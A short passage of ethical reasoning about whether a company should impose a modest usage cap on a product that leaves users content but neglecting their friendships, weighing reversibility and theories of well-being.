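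A cap is also bad for users if they are right to be content, since it takes away some of what makes them happy. But the company could remove a cap in a day, whereas people who have neglected their friends for years may not get them back. This is a good reason to impose a modest cap while studying the survey, whichever theory the company finds most plausible. If the study confirms that users are lastingly happier and that nobody else is worse off, the company will have to decide whether friendship is good for people who no longer miss it, and it can't settle that with another satisfaction survey.
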